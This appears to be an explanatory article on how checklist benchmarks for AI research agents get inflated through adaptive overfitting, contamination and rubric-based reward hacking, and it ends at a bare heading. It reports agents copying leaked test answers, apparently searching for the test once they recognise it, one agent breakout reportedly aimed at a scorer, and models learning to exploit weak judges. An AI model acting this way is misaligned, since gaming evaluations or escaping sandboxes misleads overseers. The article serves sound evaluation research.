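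For a checklist, the development requests could serve as the training set and the test requests as the hidden set. With NeuCLIR's 47 development requests, 19 test requests and a spread of 20 points between requests, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 5.4 points from chance alone. Chance would then push the difference past the experiment's threshold of 4 points nearly half the time. Because every variant faces the same requests, a test set that happened to be harder would push almost every variant past the threshold and use up the budget.

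Taken literally, the theorem would require about 1.3 million requests to check 50 variants to within 10 points with 95 per cent confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and the algorithm worked with 10,000 examples in their experiment, though that is still far more than 19 requests.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm, the Ladder, for competitions. A competition needs an accurate record of the best result so far, but doesn't need an accurate score for every failed attempt. With recall as the score, it works as follows:

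1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 5 points, and records the first score, rounded to the nearest step.
2. When a developer submits a new version, the organiser compares its score with the recorded best.
3. If the new score is higher by more than one step, the organiser rounds it, records it and shows it to the developer.
4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old best again.

If the best score so far is 50 per cent, the developer sees "50" for a version that scores 53 and "55" for one that scores 57. They can't build on small chance gains because they never see them. Only about 20 improvements of 5 points fit between 0 and 100 per cent, so the record of everything the developer has seen stays short, which limits how many bits of feedback they get.

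After *k* submissions, the recorded best differs from the true best by at most a constant times $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, with high probability. The proof assumes independent examples but lets the developer use the feedback in any way. The bound would require roughly 37,000 requests to keep the error within 10 points over 50 submissions.

Blum and Hardt also have a version that sets its own step size. It releases a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two systems. In the earlier example with 19 requests, that is about 2.8 points, so an evaluator could run this version on a small checklist. But they acknowledge that the test for an improvement is a heuristic, since the usual statistics don't hold for systems designed in response to earlier scores.

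In a simulated boosting attack on 4,000 labels, ordinary scoring became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed close to what chance would produce among independent guesses. Rescoring a real competition's 1,785 valid submissions with the Ladder hardly changed the rankings, so its restriction did little harm to honest competitors.

The Ladder doesn't remove the inflation from picking the best of 50 equally good variants. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even if the developer chooses all the submissions beforehand. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one developer has several accounts, the amount of test data needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten engineers who each test their own branch of a system and then share their results would count as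 ten accounts.

For both algorithms, *n* has to be the number of requests, because the items within a request aren't independent. The requests aren't independent draws either, because assessors choose them by hand. Neither algorithm helps once a developer has read an item.

### Evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet

In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited competitions on the website Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting. Kaggle splits each hidden test set in two. Competitors see their score on the public part throughout the competition, and their score on the private part decides the final ranking. Scores on the public part were often inflated.

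Five years later, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found much less of a problem. It compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Most showed little or no sign of adaptive overfitting. Even among the best submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effect was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy.

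Recht and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that the field had reused for years. They built new test sets by following the original procedures. According to a summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The drops seem to have come mainly from differences between the old and new images rather than from adaptive overfitting.

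Reusing test sets may have caused less overfitting in practice than theory predicted for several reasons. Models trained on the same data make similar mistakes, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer independent attempts. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that a test with many possible labels is harder to exploit than one with two. Blum and Hardt add that people who use a test set only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last are in effect following the Ladder.

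Recent experiments on tuning agree with the older results. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and chose settings such as the learning rate from 30 random configurations, once by the score on a separate validation set and once by the score on the test set. Using the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a language task in which models decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. About half of the CIFAR-10 runs gained nothing, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration. Only one pair of models changed places in the ranking on the language task, and the top model stayed the same on all five tasks. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no overfitting from tuning in about 60 per cent of runs.

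### Is a small checklist like a large test set?

A checklist benchmark may have 19 requests, or 132, which makes it much smaller than the usual test set in machine learning. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on estimating this kind of overfitting, puts the usual size at 10,000 or more, and ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images. Among the competitions scored by accuracy that Roelofs and colleagues list by size, the median number of public test examples was 3,000.

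The exceptions in the Kaggle survey look more like checklists. Two competitions with large gaps between public and private scores had few test examples. One had 400 public and 100 private, and the other had 209 of each. A third had 1,745 public examples of brain activity, but all the test data came from seven people, and the organisers had not split it at random. A checklist similarly has hundreds of items that come from a few requests.

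The results from Fregonara and colleagues also suggest that tuning on the test set raises scores more when the dataset is small. The average gain was about ten times as large on the paraphrase task, which has 4,076 examples in total, as on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000. The tasks differ in other ways, so size may not explain all of the difference. Some language-model leaderboards are a little better protected than checklists. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranks 33 models on 500 held-out questions about Thai law and gives developers a separate public set for practice. If scores vary equally from question to question, chance variation in an average over 500 questions is about a fifth of that in an average over 19.

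The feedback also differs. A Kaggle competitor normally sees a score, while the developer of a research system may see exactly which facts are missing and can add them to the prompt. All 228 items would fit in a few pages, whereas a learning rate affects the whole model and can't store a fact such as the size of Johnson's award. The tuning experiments are therefore better evidence about selecting on scores than about copying items. They also used random search, in which no configuration depends on earlier results, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that a person who tunes step by step could overfit more.

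A checklist is harder to guess than a set of yes-or-no labels. The boosting attack works on labels because a random guess is right half the time, but a random sentence about Roundup will almost never match a checklist item. The attacker needs a supply of plausible facts. But any good research system provides one, so the developer only has to find out which ones earn points.

Two teams could measure the effect by starting from the same system and making 50 rounds of changes. One team would see total scores after each round, and the other would see item verdicts and texts. Each team would then test its final version on new requests with new checklists. The difference between its old and new scores, corrected for the difficulty of the new requests, would show how much it had overfitted.

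The reassuring results on rankings apply only when all teams tune on the test data to a similar extent. If one team has had 50 rounds with a checklist and its competitors have had none, only that team's score is inflated. In the earlier table, CRUCIBLE leads the next-best system by 7.6 points of recall. Nothing suggests that this lead comes from selection, but picking the best of 50 equally good variants, with noise of 3 points, would produce a lead almost as large.

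## How does the checklist reach the system through training data or web search?

A checklist can reach a system even if the system's developer has never looked at it. If an evaluator publishes the checklist, a copy can end up among the web pages that companies use to train language models. The system can also find the checklist, or the article it was based on, while searching the web during the test. Training data affects only models trained after the checklist went online, but taking the page down later doesn't undo the training. Web search can bring the checklist to older models too, though only while the page or a copy of it stays up.

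### Items and articles in the training data

If someone publishes the Roundup checklist and a company's web crawler collects the page, a model trained on that page could learn to connect the request with Johnson's award and its later reduction, and mention both without having found a source. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this direct contamination. The term covers rewordings and translations of an item as well as exact copies. The paper cites an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) to the level of GPT-4.

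Companies sometimes train on public test material deliberately, and even they can be wrong about which material they used. Anthropic reported in the first version of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. It later corrected the report to say that it had also trained on the public test set, and replaced its chart of public-test scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

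Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a model was trained on benchmark questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports tests of several detectors on a model that was. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, three of the detectors scored between 47 and 55 per cent, where guessing would score 50. A detector that used a reference for comparison did much better, but outsiders rarely have a clean version of the model to use as the reference.

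It is easier to check whether test material is online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For 13.8 per cent of them, the search results contained the exact text of the correct answer and more than 30 per cent of the question's eight-word sequences. But models don't necessarily benefit when a question is online. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) reports contamination rates of 1 to 47 per cent across six multiple-choice tests. Models generally did much better on the contaminated questions in two of the tests, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

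A checklist is probably harder to memorise than a multiple-choice answer, since the model has to connect one request with dozens of facts. But if experts drew the checklist from a published article, that article can be in the training data even if the checklist is not. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination and point out that keeping the test secret does not prevent it.

Whether this makes the score misleading depends on what it is meant to measure. Someone who wants to know about the Roundup lawsuits doesn't mind if the model remembered the award, as long as the sum is right and the report cites a source. But if the model remembered it, the score is weak evidence that the system could research a case from last week. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents without search tools answered up to 44.5 per cent of the questions in BrowseComp, which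 tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. Some of those answers may come from copies of the test and others from ordinary knowledge, and we can't tell from the percentage how many came from each.

### Finding the answers during the test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) were the first to report systems finding test answers by searching. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three short-answer tests and recorded every source the agents retrieved. They then looked for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data.

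One of the three tests was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 difficult questions in more than a hundred fields. Each agent retrieved a copy of the test while answering about 3.4 per cent of its questions. The rate was about 1 per cent for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2 to 4 per cent for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The original HLE and GPQA files had restricted access, but other users had reposted the material without restrictions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a reposted copy and gave that instead.

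Agents scored higher on HLE when they had retrieved a copy, but no higher on GPQA. This comparison can overstate or understate the benefit of a copy, because the questions that lead an agent to one may be easier or harder than the rest. Han's team therefore reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 per cent, and one agent turned out to have benefited on GPQA as well. If the fall is 15 percentage points and 3 per cent of a test's questions are contaminated, contamination inflates the overall score by about half a percentage point.

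That estimate covers only one website, and the search for copies relied on test names appearing in web addresses. The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face when Han and colleagues tried them.

### Three grades of leakage

A page about a test doesn't necessarily contain its answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore separate three grades of leakage:

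- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include a web address that points to test material, for example because it contains the name of the test.
- Question-context leakage: the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage on which its author based it, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the agent retrieves the question together with the correct answer.

They tested for all three on 6,803 questions from six medical tests. They did most of the work with Tongyi DeepResearch, a publicly available agent whose logs record every search, every page it opened and its reasoning at each turn.

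Each grade has its own detector. For metadata, software compares web addresses with a list of patterns. For context, the software finds the longest stretch of text shared by the question and the page, then divides its length by the question's. For answers, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks whether a page contains long verbatim passages from the question paired with the correct answer. A similar practice question about a different patient doesn't count.

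People checked only the answer detector. On the MedQA test, about 95 per cent of the cases it flagged were real, but nobody looked for cases it had missed, so its recall there is unknown. On the first 160 questions of another test, Medbullets, all the flagged cases were real, and the detector found 83 per cent of the real cases. The 83 per cent figure is based on a dozen cases at most, because the detector flagged only ten turns in all of Medbullets.

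The address patterns are much cruder. Wang's team warn that their list misses some websites, but it probably also flags unrelated ones. It includes every page on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and addresses containing words such as "test" and "question", so a page about blood tests could count as test material.

The table groups together all questions for which the agent found an explicit answer, whether or not it had also found the question without the answer.

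| Test | Questions | Answer found | Correct when found | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 33 (97.1%) | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 41 (97.6%) | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 481 (94.9%) | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 17 (73.9%) | 40.6% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 3 (100%) | 24.8% |
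| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 8 (88.9%) | 76.2% |

Wang and colleagues write that accuracy exceeds 95 per cent once the agent has found the answer, however difficult the test. This is roughly true of the first three tests, although accuracy was only 90.2 per cent on 183 MedMCQA questions where all three grades of leakage occurred. It isn't true of MedXpertQA, and the perfect result on HLE is based on only three questions. Agents can still answer incorrectly after finding the answer, partly because websites sometimes list the options in a different order from the test.

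Even on MedXpertQA, the agent did far better than usual when it had found the answer. In the MedQA logs, the agent's current prediction was correct in 8 per cent of cases on the turn when it found the answer and in 90 per cent one turn later. Some of that increase is due to the scoring, which counts a turn without a prediction as wrong.

A statistical model of the turns shows a similar pattern. Once the agent had found the answer, its chance of reaching a correct prediction on any given turn was 2.2 to 8.9 times as high, depending on the test, though the Medbullets result narrowly missed statistical significance. Metadata leakage gave no such advantage, and on five of the six tests the agent was less likely to reach a correct prediction after it. But finding the question without the answer was often a step towards finding both.

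### Where the 4 per cent comes from

Wang's team conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 per cent. This matches their results for HLE, where the agent got 24.8 per cent of all 149 questions right, but 20.8 per cent of the 77 for which no suspicious address turned up. Treating the gap as inflation assumes that those 77 questions were as hard as the others.

The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions. If it would otherwise have got all three wrong, the leaked answers raised its score by 2 points. The rest of the gap would have to come from pages that did not contain the answer, or from differences in difficulty.

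On MedMCQA, the same calculation gives the implausible result that contamination lowered the agent's score by about 3 points, even though the agent had found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It scored 87.3 per cent on the whole test and 90.2 per cent on the questions without suspicious addresses. A likely explanation is that difficult questions take more searches, and every search is another chance to hit a page about the test.

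A better estimate covers only the 507 questions with leaked answers. The agent got about 85 per cent of the other MedMCQA questions right. If it would have matched that rate on the 507 without help, the leaked answers added about 2.5 points to its score on the whole test. This still assumes that the two sets of questions are equally hard, so rerunning the questions with the pages blocked, as Han's team did, would be more convincing.

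Results from commercial systems also show that a system can see the answers without its score rising much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99 per cent with web search and 97 per cent without it, so searching can have added only 2 points overall. The underlying model seems to have been able to answer most of the questions already, perhaps partly because its training data included the same pages.

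Step Deep Research had a leakage rate of 9 per cent on the same questions. Valyu Deep Research, which searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had a rate of zero. But on PubMedQA, a test whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, Valyu's rate was 65 or 78 per cent (the paper gives both figures). Restricting a search tool to certain sources therefore doesn't protect against leakage if the test comes from those sources.

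Contamination is less likely when the answers are long and unusual. In *Agent2World* (2025), a research agent gathers information for writing programs that simulate an environment. A check of the agent's retrieval logs for 50 tasks found no sequence of ten words or symbols shared with the target programs. The check would miss a solution worded differently, but it suggests that web access alone does not necessarily contaminate a test.

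### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Some companies now correct their published scores for this problem. In 2026, Anthropic revised the BrowseComp results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving its software for detecting "unintended solutions". The software flagged 11 problems in the multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the new answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

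Three lost answers lowered the multi-agent score by 0.24 points, which implies a test of about 1,250 questions, so the 11 flagged solutions were less than 1 per cent of the total. For the best single-agent result, Anthropic marked three newly flagged solutions as wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. Marking all 11 flagged multi-agent solutions as wrong would have lowered that version's score by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Marking every leaked answer as wrong can overcorrect, because the system might have found many of them without the leak.

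These corrections don't separate the cases by cause. In ordinary contamination, an agent researching the question happens upon a page with the answer. An agent may also recognise that the question belongs to a test and search for the test instead. Anthropic linked its correction to a post about evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which suggests that such recognition played a part in at least some cases. Evaluators need to know which happened, because an agent looking for the test may find copies that an ordinary search would never turn up.

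In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. An independent investigation that Angulo and colleagues cite concluded that the agents were after the test's scorer.

### Finding the expert's article

All these tests have short answers, and a leaked answer usually helps with one question. For a research report, a single article can supply most of the checklist. In DeepResearch Bench II, each source article had to satisfy at least 90 per cent of its draft checklist's items on information and on analysis, but the best system that Li and colleagues tested satisfied only 45 per cent of all items. A system that found the article and summarised it thoroughly could score far higher without seeing the checklist.

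In Wang's grading, an article without the answer key would usually count as question context, which did not reliably help agents on the medical tests. For a report, though, such an article can be almost as useful as the answer key. Suppose a system normally covers 45 per cent of the items, but covers 90 per cent when it finds the source article. If it finds only 13 of the benchmark's 132 articles, its average recall rises by about 4.5 points, which is close to the largest effect in the medical study.

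DeepResearch Bench II has a rule against this. On Mercor's leaderboard, systems may not consult the source article, and they get credit only for rediscovering its findings independently. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), on a research system tested with the benchmark, explains how the official grading software enforces the rule. If the sentence that supports a checklist item cites a blocked article, the item scores −1. The software also keeps the checklist and the article's text out of the system's prompt.

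This penalty only catches a system that cites the article, so a system could read the article, follow its references and cite those instead. Its report would look like independent research, although the article's author had already decided which facts mattered. Blocking the page during the search would be stricter, but the block would also have to cover copies. Li's team chose articles whose licences allow reuse and adaptation, so other websites can legally host copies and translations. Press releases and later papers may also repeat the main findings.

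The rule is fair to systems only if they can find the facts somewhere else. Li's team had experts check that the checklist items on information used only publicly accessible data. If the source article were a review of the Roundup litigation, for example, a system could find Johnson's award in court records or 2018 news reports without knowing that the review existed, and it would deserve full credit.

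Items on analysis are harder to recover. The review might argue that the early verdicts changed how Bayer approached later cases. Another researcher with the same court records could reach that conclusion or a different one that is just as sensible. A system that matches the review's conclusion may have reasoned well or read a summary of the review on an unblocked page. The score doesn't show which, but the record of pages the system opened might.

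Finding the material behind a checklist isn't always a leak. NeuCLIR's systems were supposed to find the news articles that its assessors had worked from, and the task was difficult because they had to choose a few facts from millions of documents. A document reveals more of the checklist when the checklist follows it closely. A system that finds a court judgment on Roundup still has to select facts from it, whereas in an expert review, experts have already selected them.

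By this standard, the Wikipedia pages behind *DRBench Pro* are less of a problem than they seem, because Huang and colleagues drew each checklist from links between many pages and no single page contains all the items. A system that uses Wikipedia still has to work out which links to follow. ResearchQA is closer to DeepResearch Bench II. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* explains that many of ResearchQA's items come from published survey papers. A question based on one survey has the same weakness as a request based on one review, and with 21,400 questions the list of pages to block would be very long.

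ResearchRubrics has no source articles to find, since experts wrote its checklist items themselves. But Sharma and colleagues have published all their requests and checklists, so a system that searches for the wording of a request could find the items. This would be equivalent to explicit answer leakage and would reveal about 26 items at once.

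## What happens when a system is trained on checklist scores?

Universities and companies now train research systems by grading thousands of practice answers against checklists and adjusting the model towards the answers that score best. Such a system may do better on a hidden checklist because it has become better at research, or because it has learned habits that satisfy checklists and judges in general. It can learn those habits from checklists unrelated to the test, even if none of the hidden items leak.

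### One step of training

The usual method is a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One step works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16.
2. A model judge marks each item on that prompt's checklist as met or not.
3. Software turns the verdicts into a weighted score, *R*, for each answer.
4. It compares each score with the rest of the group:

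$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

5. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely.

Suppose four answers to the Roundup request score 40, 50, 50 and 60 per cent. Their values of *A* are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the entire last answer more likely, including sentences that earned no credit. If high-scoring answers tend to end with a list of caveats, the model will learn to add caveats, whether or not the caveats earned the points.

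An item affects the update only if the answers differ on it. If every answer meets an item, or every answer misses it, the item adds the same amount to each score and cancels out in step 4. In the medical training run that *RuACT* reports, all eight answers missed the item in 25 per cent of cases and all eight met it in 36 per cent, so about 61 per cent of the judge's verdicts had no effect on the update.

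### The test's own checklist, or others like it

If the practice prompts include the test requests and their checklists, the model is being trained on the test, because the scores leak the checklist items. The model is never shown the item "States that the jury awarded Dewayne Johnson $289 million", but answers that happen to give the sum score higher than answers that don't, and after enough training steps the model gives it every time.

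Training on other checklists of the same style is common, and most people would consider it legitimate. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a research agent on about 9,000 questions from public collections, then tested it on four benchmarks that also grade with checklists. Reinforcement learning raised its scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points over a version that had only imitated example reports. The largest gain was on a literature-review benchmark that also scores citations, which the training rewarded separately.

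*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) built on this work and tested its agent on four checklist benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics. The agent was also taught to write its own checklist before searching, listing the facts it needs, the analysis to offer and the faults to avoid. This is a sensible way to plan a report, much like CRUCIBLE's first step, and it also gives the agent practice at predicting what a checklist will contain.

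Training and test collections can overlap by accident. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained on science prompts from a collection built partly from ResearchQA, and these prompts included 335 of the 703 questions in ResearchQA's validation set. They left those questions out of their reported results, and the remaining test checklists shared no items with the training checklists.

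A leaked checklist raises a model's score far more than training on checklist scores does. Mahmoud and colleagues started with a small model that scored 25 per cent on a set of medical prompts, as graded by a panel of three stronger models. Training it on other prompts' checklists, with a weak judge, raised this to 38 per cent at best. When they instead put each prompt's own checklist into the instructions, the untrained model scored 75 per cent. The gain from training is smaller, but it carries over to checklists the model has never seen, so keeping a checklist secret does not prevent it.

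### Learning to please the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training four times, using either medical or science prompts and either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The judge graded about a million answers in each medical run, which gave the model far more chances to find the judge's weaknesses than a developer testing by hand would have.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the checklist items that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

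| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of these rejections would occur even if the model learned nothing, because a judge's random mistakes also switch items from missed to met. The rise in rejections is therefore better evidence than their level. But the rise could also happen because the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the switches once a model runs out of real improvements.

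Scores on HealthBench support the more worrying reading. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 per cent to 29.3 by step 200, then got worse, falling to 27.7 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.6 per cent. Larger models didn't solve the problem. The share of rejected credits also rose by about 25 points for models two and four times the size.

Anyone watching only the weak judge's scores would have seen steady progress to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without it:

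$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, checklist})\big]$$

The average is per token, the small unit of text in which models write. Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to follow the checklist without being given it. Within each run, Δ had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

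Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge to study the same process. Their judge scored answers normally, then added 0.5 if an answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself. This bonus was large, since an ordinary score above 0.5 counted as success. A small model learned to exploit it in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. In both datasets, the model found features sooner when they were already more common in good answers.

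The self-praising model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. Real judges probably have weaker preferences than this, so the experiment is better evidence of how the damage happens than of how large it would be.

### More complete and less accurate

A strong judge can't make up for items missing from the checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers from the medical model they had trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of prompts when it had the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent when it didn't.

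They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the checklist, on the team's own prompts and on HealthBench, which had played no part in the training:

| Quality | Own prompts: untrained | Trained | HealthBench: untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
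| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The likely cause is the mix of items in the training checklists. About 90 per cent of the weight was on items that reward an answer for containing something, and only 9 per cent was on items that reward it for being correct throughout or for leaving something out. Checklist writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be wrong or tedious. The model improved most on items that require a safety disclaimer, meeting 26 per cent of them before training and 60 per cent after. On items about errors and unwanted content, it went from 52 to 50 per cent.

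The longer answers contained more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims didn't seem to rise as answers met more of the checklist, so the material the model added was probably about as reliable as the rest.

The judges' instructions may have influenced the result. The judges had to rate conciseness and relevance separately before giving an overall rating, and were told to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A reader who wanted all the information in one place might have chosen differently, and no people took part in the comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each model only once. Still, all three judges agreed that completeness had improved and overall quality had fallen.

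The HealthBench result matters most for hidden checklists. The model had never trained on HealthBench's doctor-written checklists, but its score on them still rose from 21 to 31 per cent. Judges who couldn't see the checklists thought its answers were slightly worse overall, and preferred the untrained model in 57 per cent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The higher score reflected a real gain in completeness, but it wasn't a reliable measure of overall quality.

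### Dropping items at random

*Rubric Dropout* tests a simple remedy. Yang's team first trained an 8-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to unfamiliar questions. On a difficult part of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

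By then the model was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. Some of the checklist items used in training encourage this. For a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation, the 16 items require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, two mentions each of two medical names for the injury, and brevity.

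The remedy is to leave a different random selection of checklist items out of the score at each training step. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the full list in one pass, so this requires no extra grading.

To see why it might work, let $d_k$ be the number of points by which item *k* puts an answer ahead of its group's average. If each item has a probability *f* of being dropped, the answer's total lead has

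$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k d_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single item, and another leads by 1 point on each of six items. With *f* at 50 per cent, both have an average lead of 3 points. But the first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, so its standard deviation is 3, compared with 1.2 for the second. Training therefore rewards broadly better answers more steadily than answers that exploit one item. Yang and colleagues call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

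The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Items dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping checklist items raised the score late in training by up to 7 points but hardly changed the peak medical score. Even the best science run lost more than 16 points after its peak. With 60 per cent of items dropped, the medical score was slightly lower than with none dropped, perhaps because too few items remained to represent a good answer.

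Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better model than dropping checklist items and continuing to train, but it is hard to know when to stop. A developer who uses scores on the hidden checklist to decide is adaptively overfitting to it, so the decision has to be based on a stronger judge's scores on separate prompts, or on something like Δ.

The smaller gains may also be luck, because Yang and colleagues trained nearly every version only once. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical prompts with half the checklist items dropped. Its late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 for ordinary training. The largest medical gain they report, 3 points, comes from the first run, and the second run showed no gain.

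A similar doubt applies to their refinement, which drops items with similar wording together. If two items check for the same thing, this removes both half the time. Dropping half the items independently would remove both only a quarter of the time, and any item left would still reward the same trick. The refinement added between 0.8 and 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from the model with repeated runs, and comparing the other two runs gives a loss of 1.1 instead.

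### Rewriting the items

Other teams change the checklist itself. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes between an item that has a loophole and a list that has no item against a new trick. A model can exploit either fault during training, so *CARE* updates the items as the tricks appear.

Shao and colleagues did this with DR Tulu. They started with checklist items that a language model had written from web search results. At each step, the model read the agent's latest answers and added items for useful facts that some of them contained. It also added negative items for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word, which makes citations look accurate. To limit the list's length, the software kept the items on which the answers differed most.

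This method can stop a trick only while some answers still avoid it. Once every answer uses the trick, a negative item against it gives them all the same penalty, so the software discards the item.

*RuACT* splits checklist items that every answer meets into finer ones. For example, "States that the court later reduced the award" might become separate items on the new sum and the judge's reasons. The resulting scores agreed with an independent judge's ranking 60.8 per cent of the time, up from 57.7 but still only moderately better than chance. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes another method, which shows the model the checklist early in training and gradually withdraws it so that the model absorbs the standards. *HarnessRL* (2026) mentions a method that writes a new checklist for every pair of answers.

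Developers can also repair a checklist before training starts. In RubricArmor, a method described in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model attacks the list by writing a bad answer that meets every item. For a question about the capital of France, an answer could name Paris, place it in Asia and still get full marks. A second model confirms that the fault is serious, a third revises the items, and the judge checks that the bad answer now loses points. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

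The repaired lists picked the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 for the best rival method and 70.1 for unrepaired lists. Most of the gain over unrepaired lists depended on the attacker writing out a bad answer, because accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when it just described possible faults. Models trained on the repaired lists had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a narrow margin. They kept their lead when the scoring corrected for length, which suggests that they hadn't won by padding their answers, but this is only indirect evidence about whether they were exploiting the lists.

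The experiments used general questions and lists of fewer than five items on average. A research report can be wrong in many more ways than an answer about Paris, and each repair covers only the fault the attacker thought of. Still, an evaluator could test a hidden checklist in the same way, by asking a colleague to write a poor Roundup report that meets every item. If the colleague finds this easy, a trained system may learn to do it too.

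### A secret list and a familiar judge

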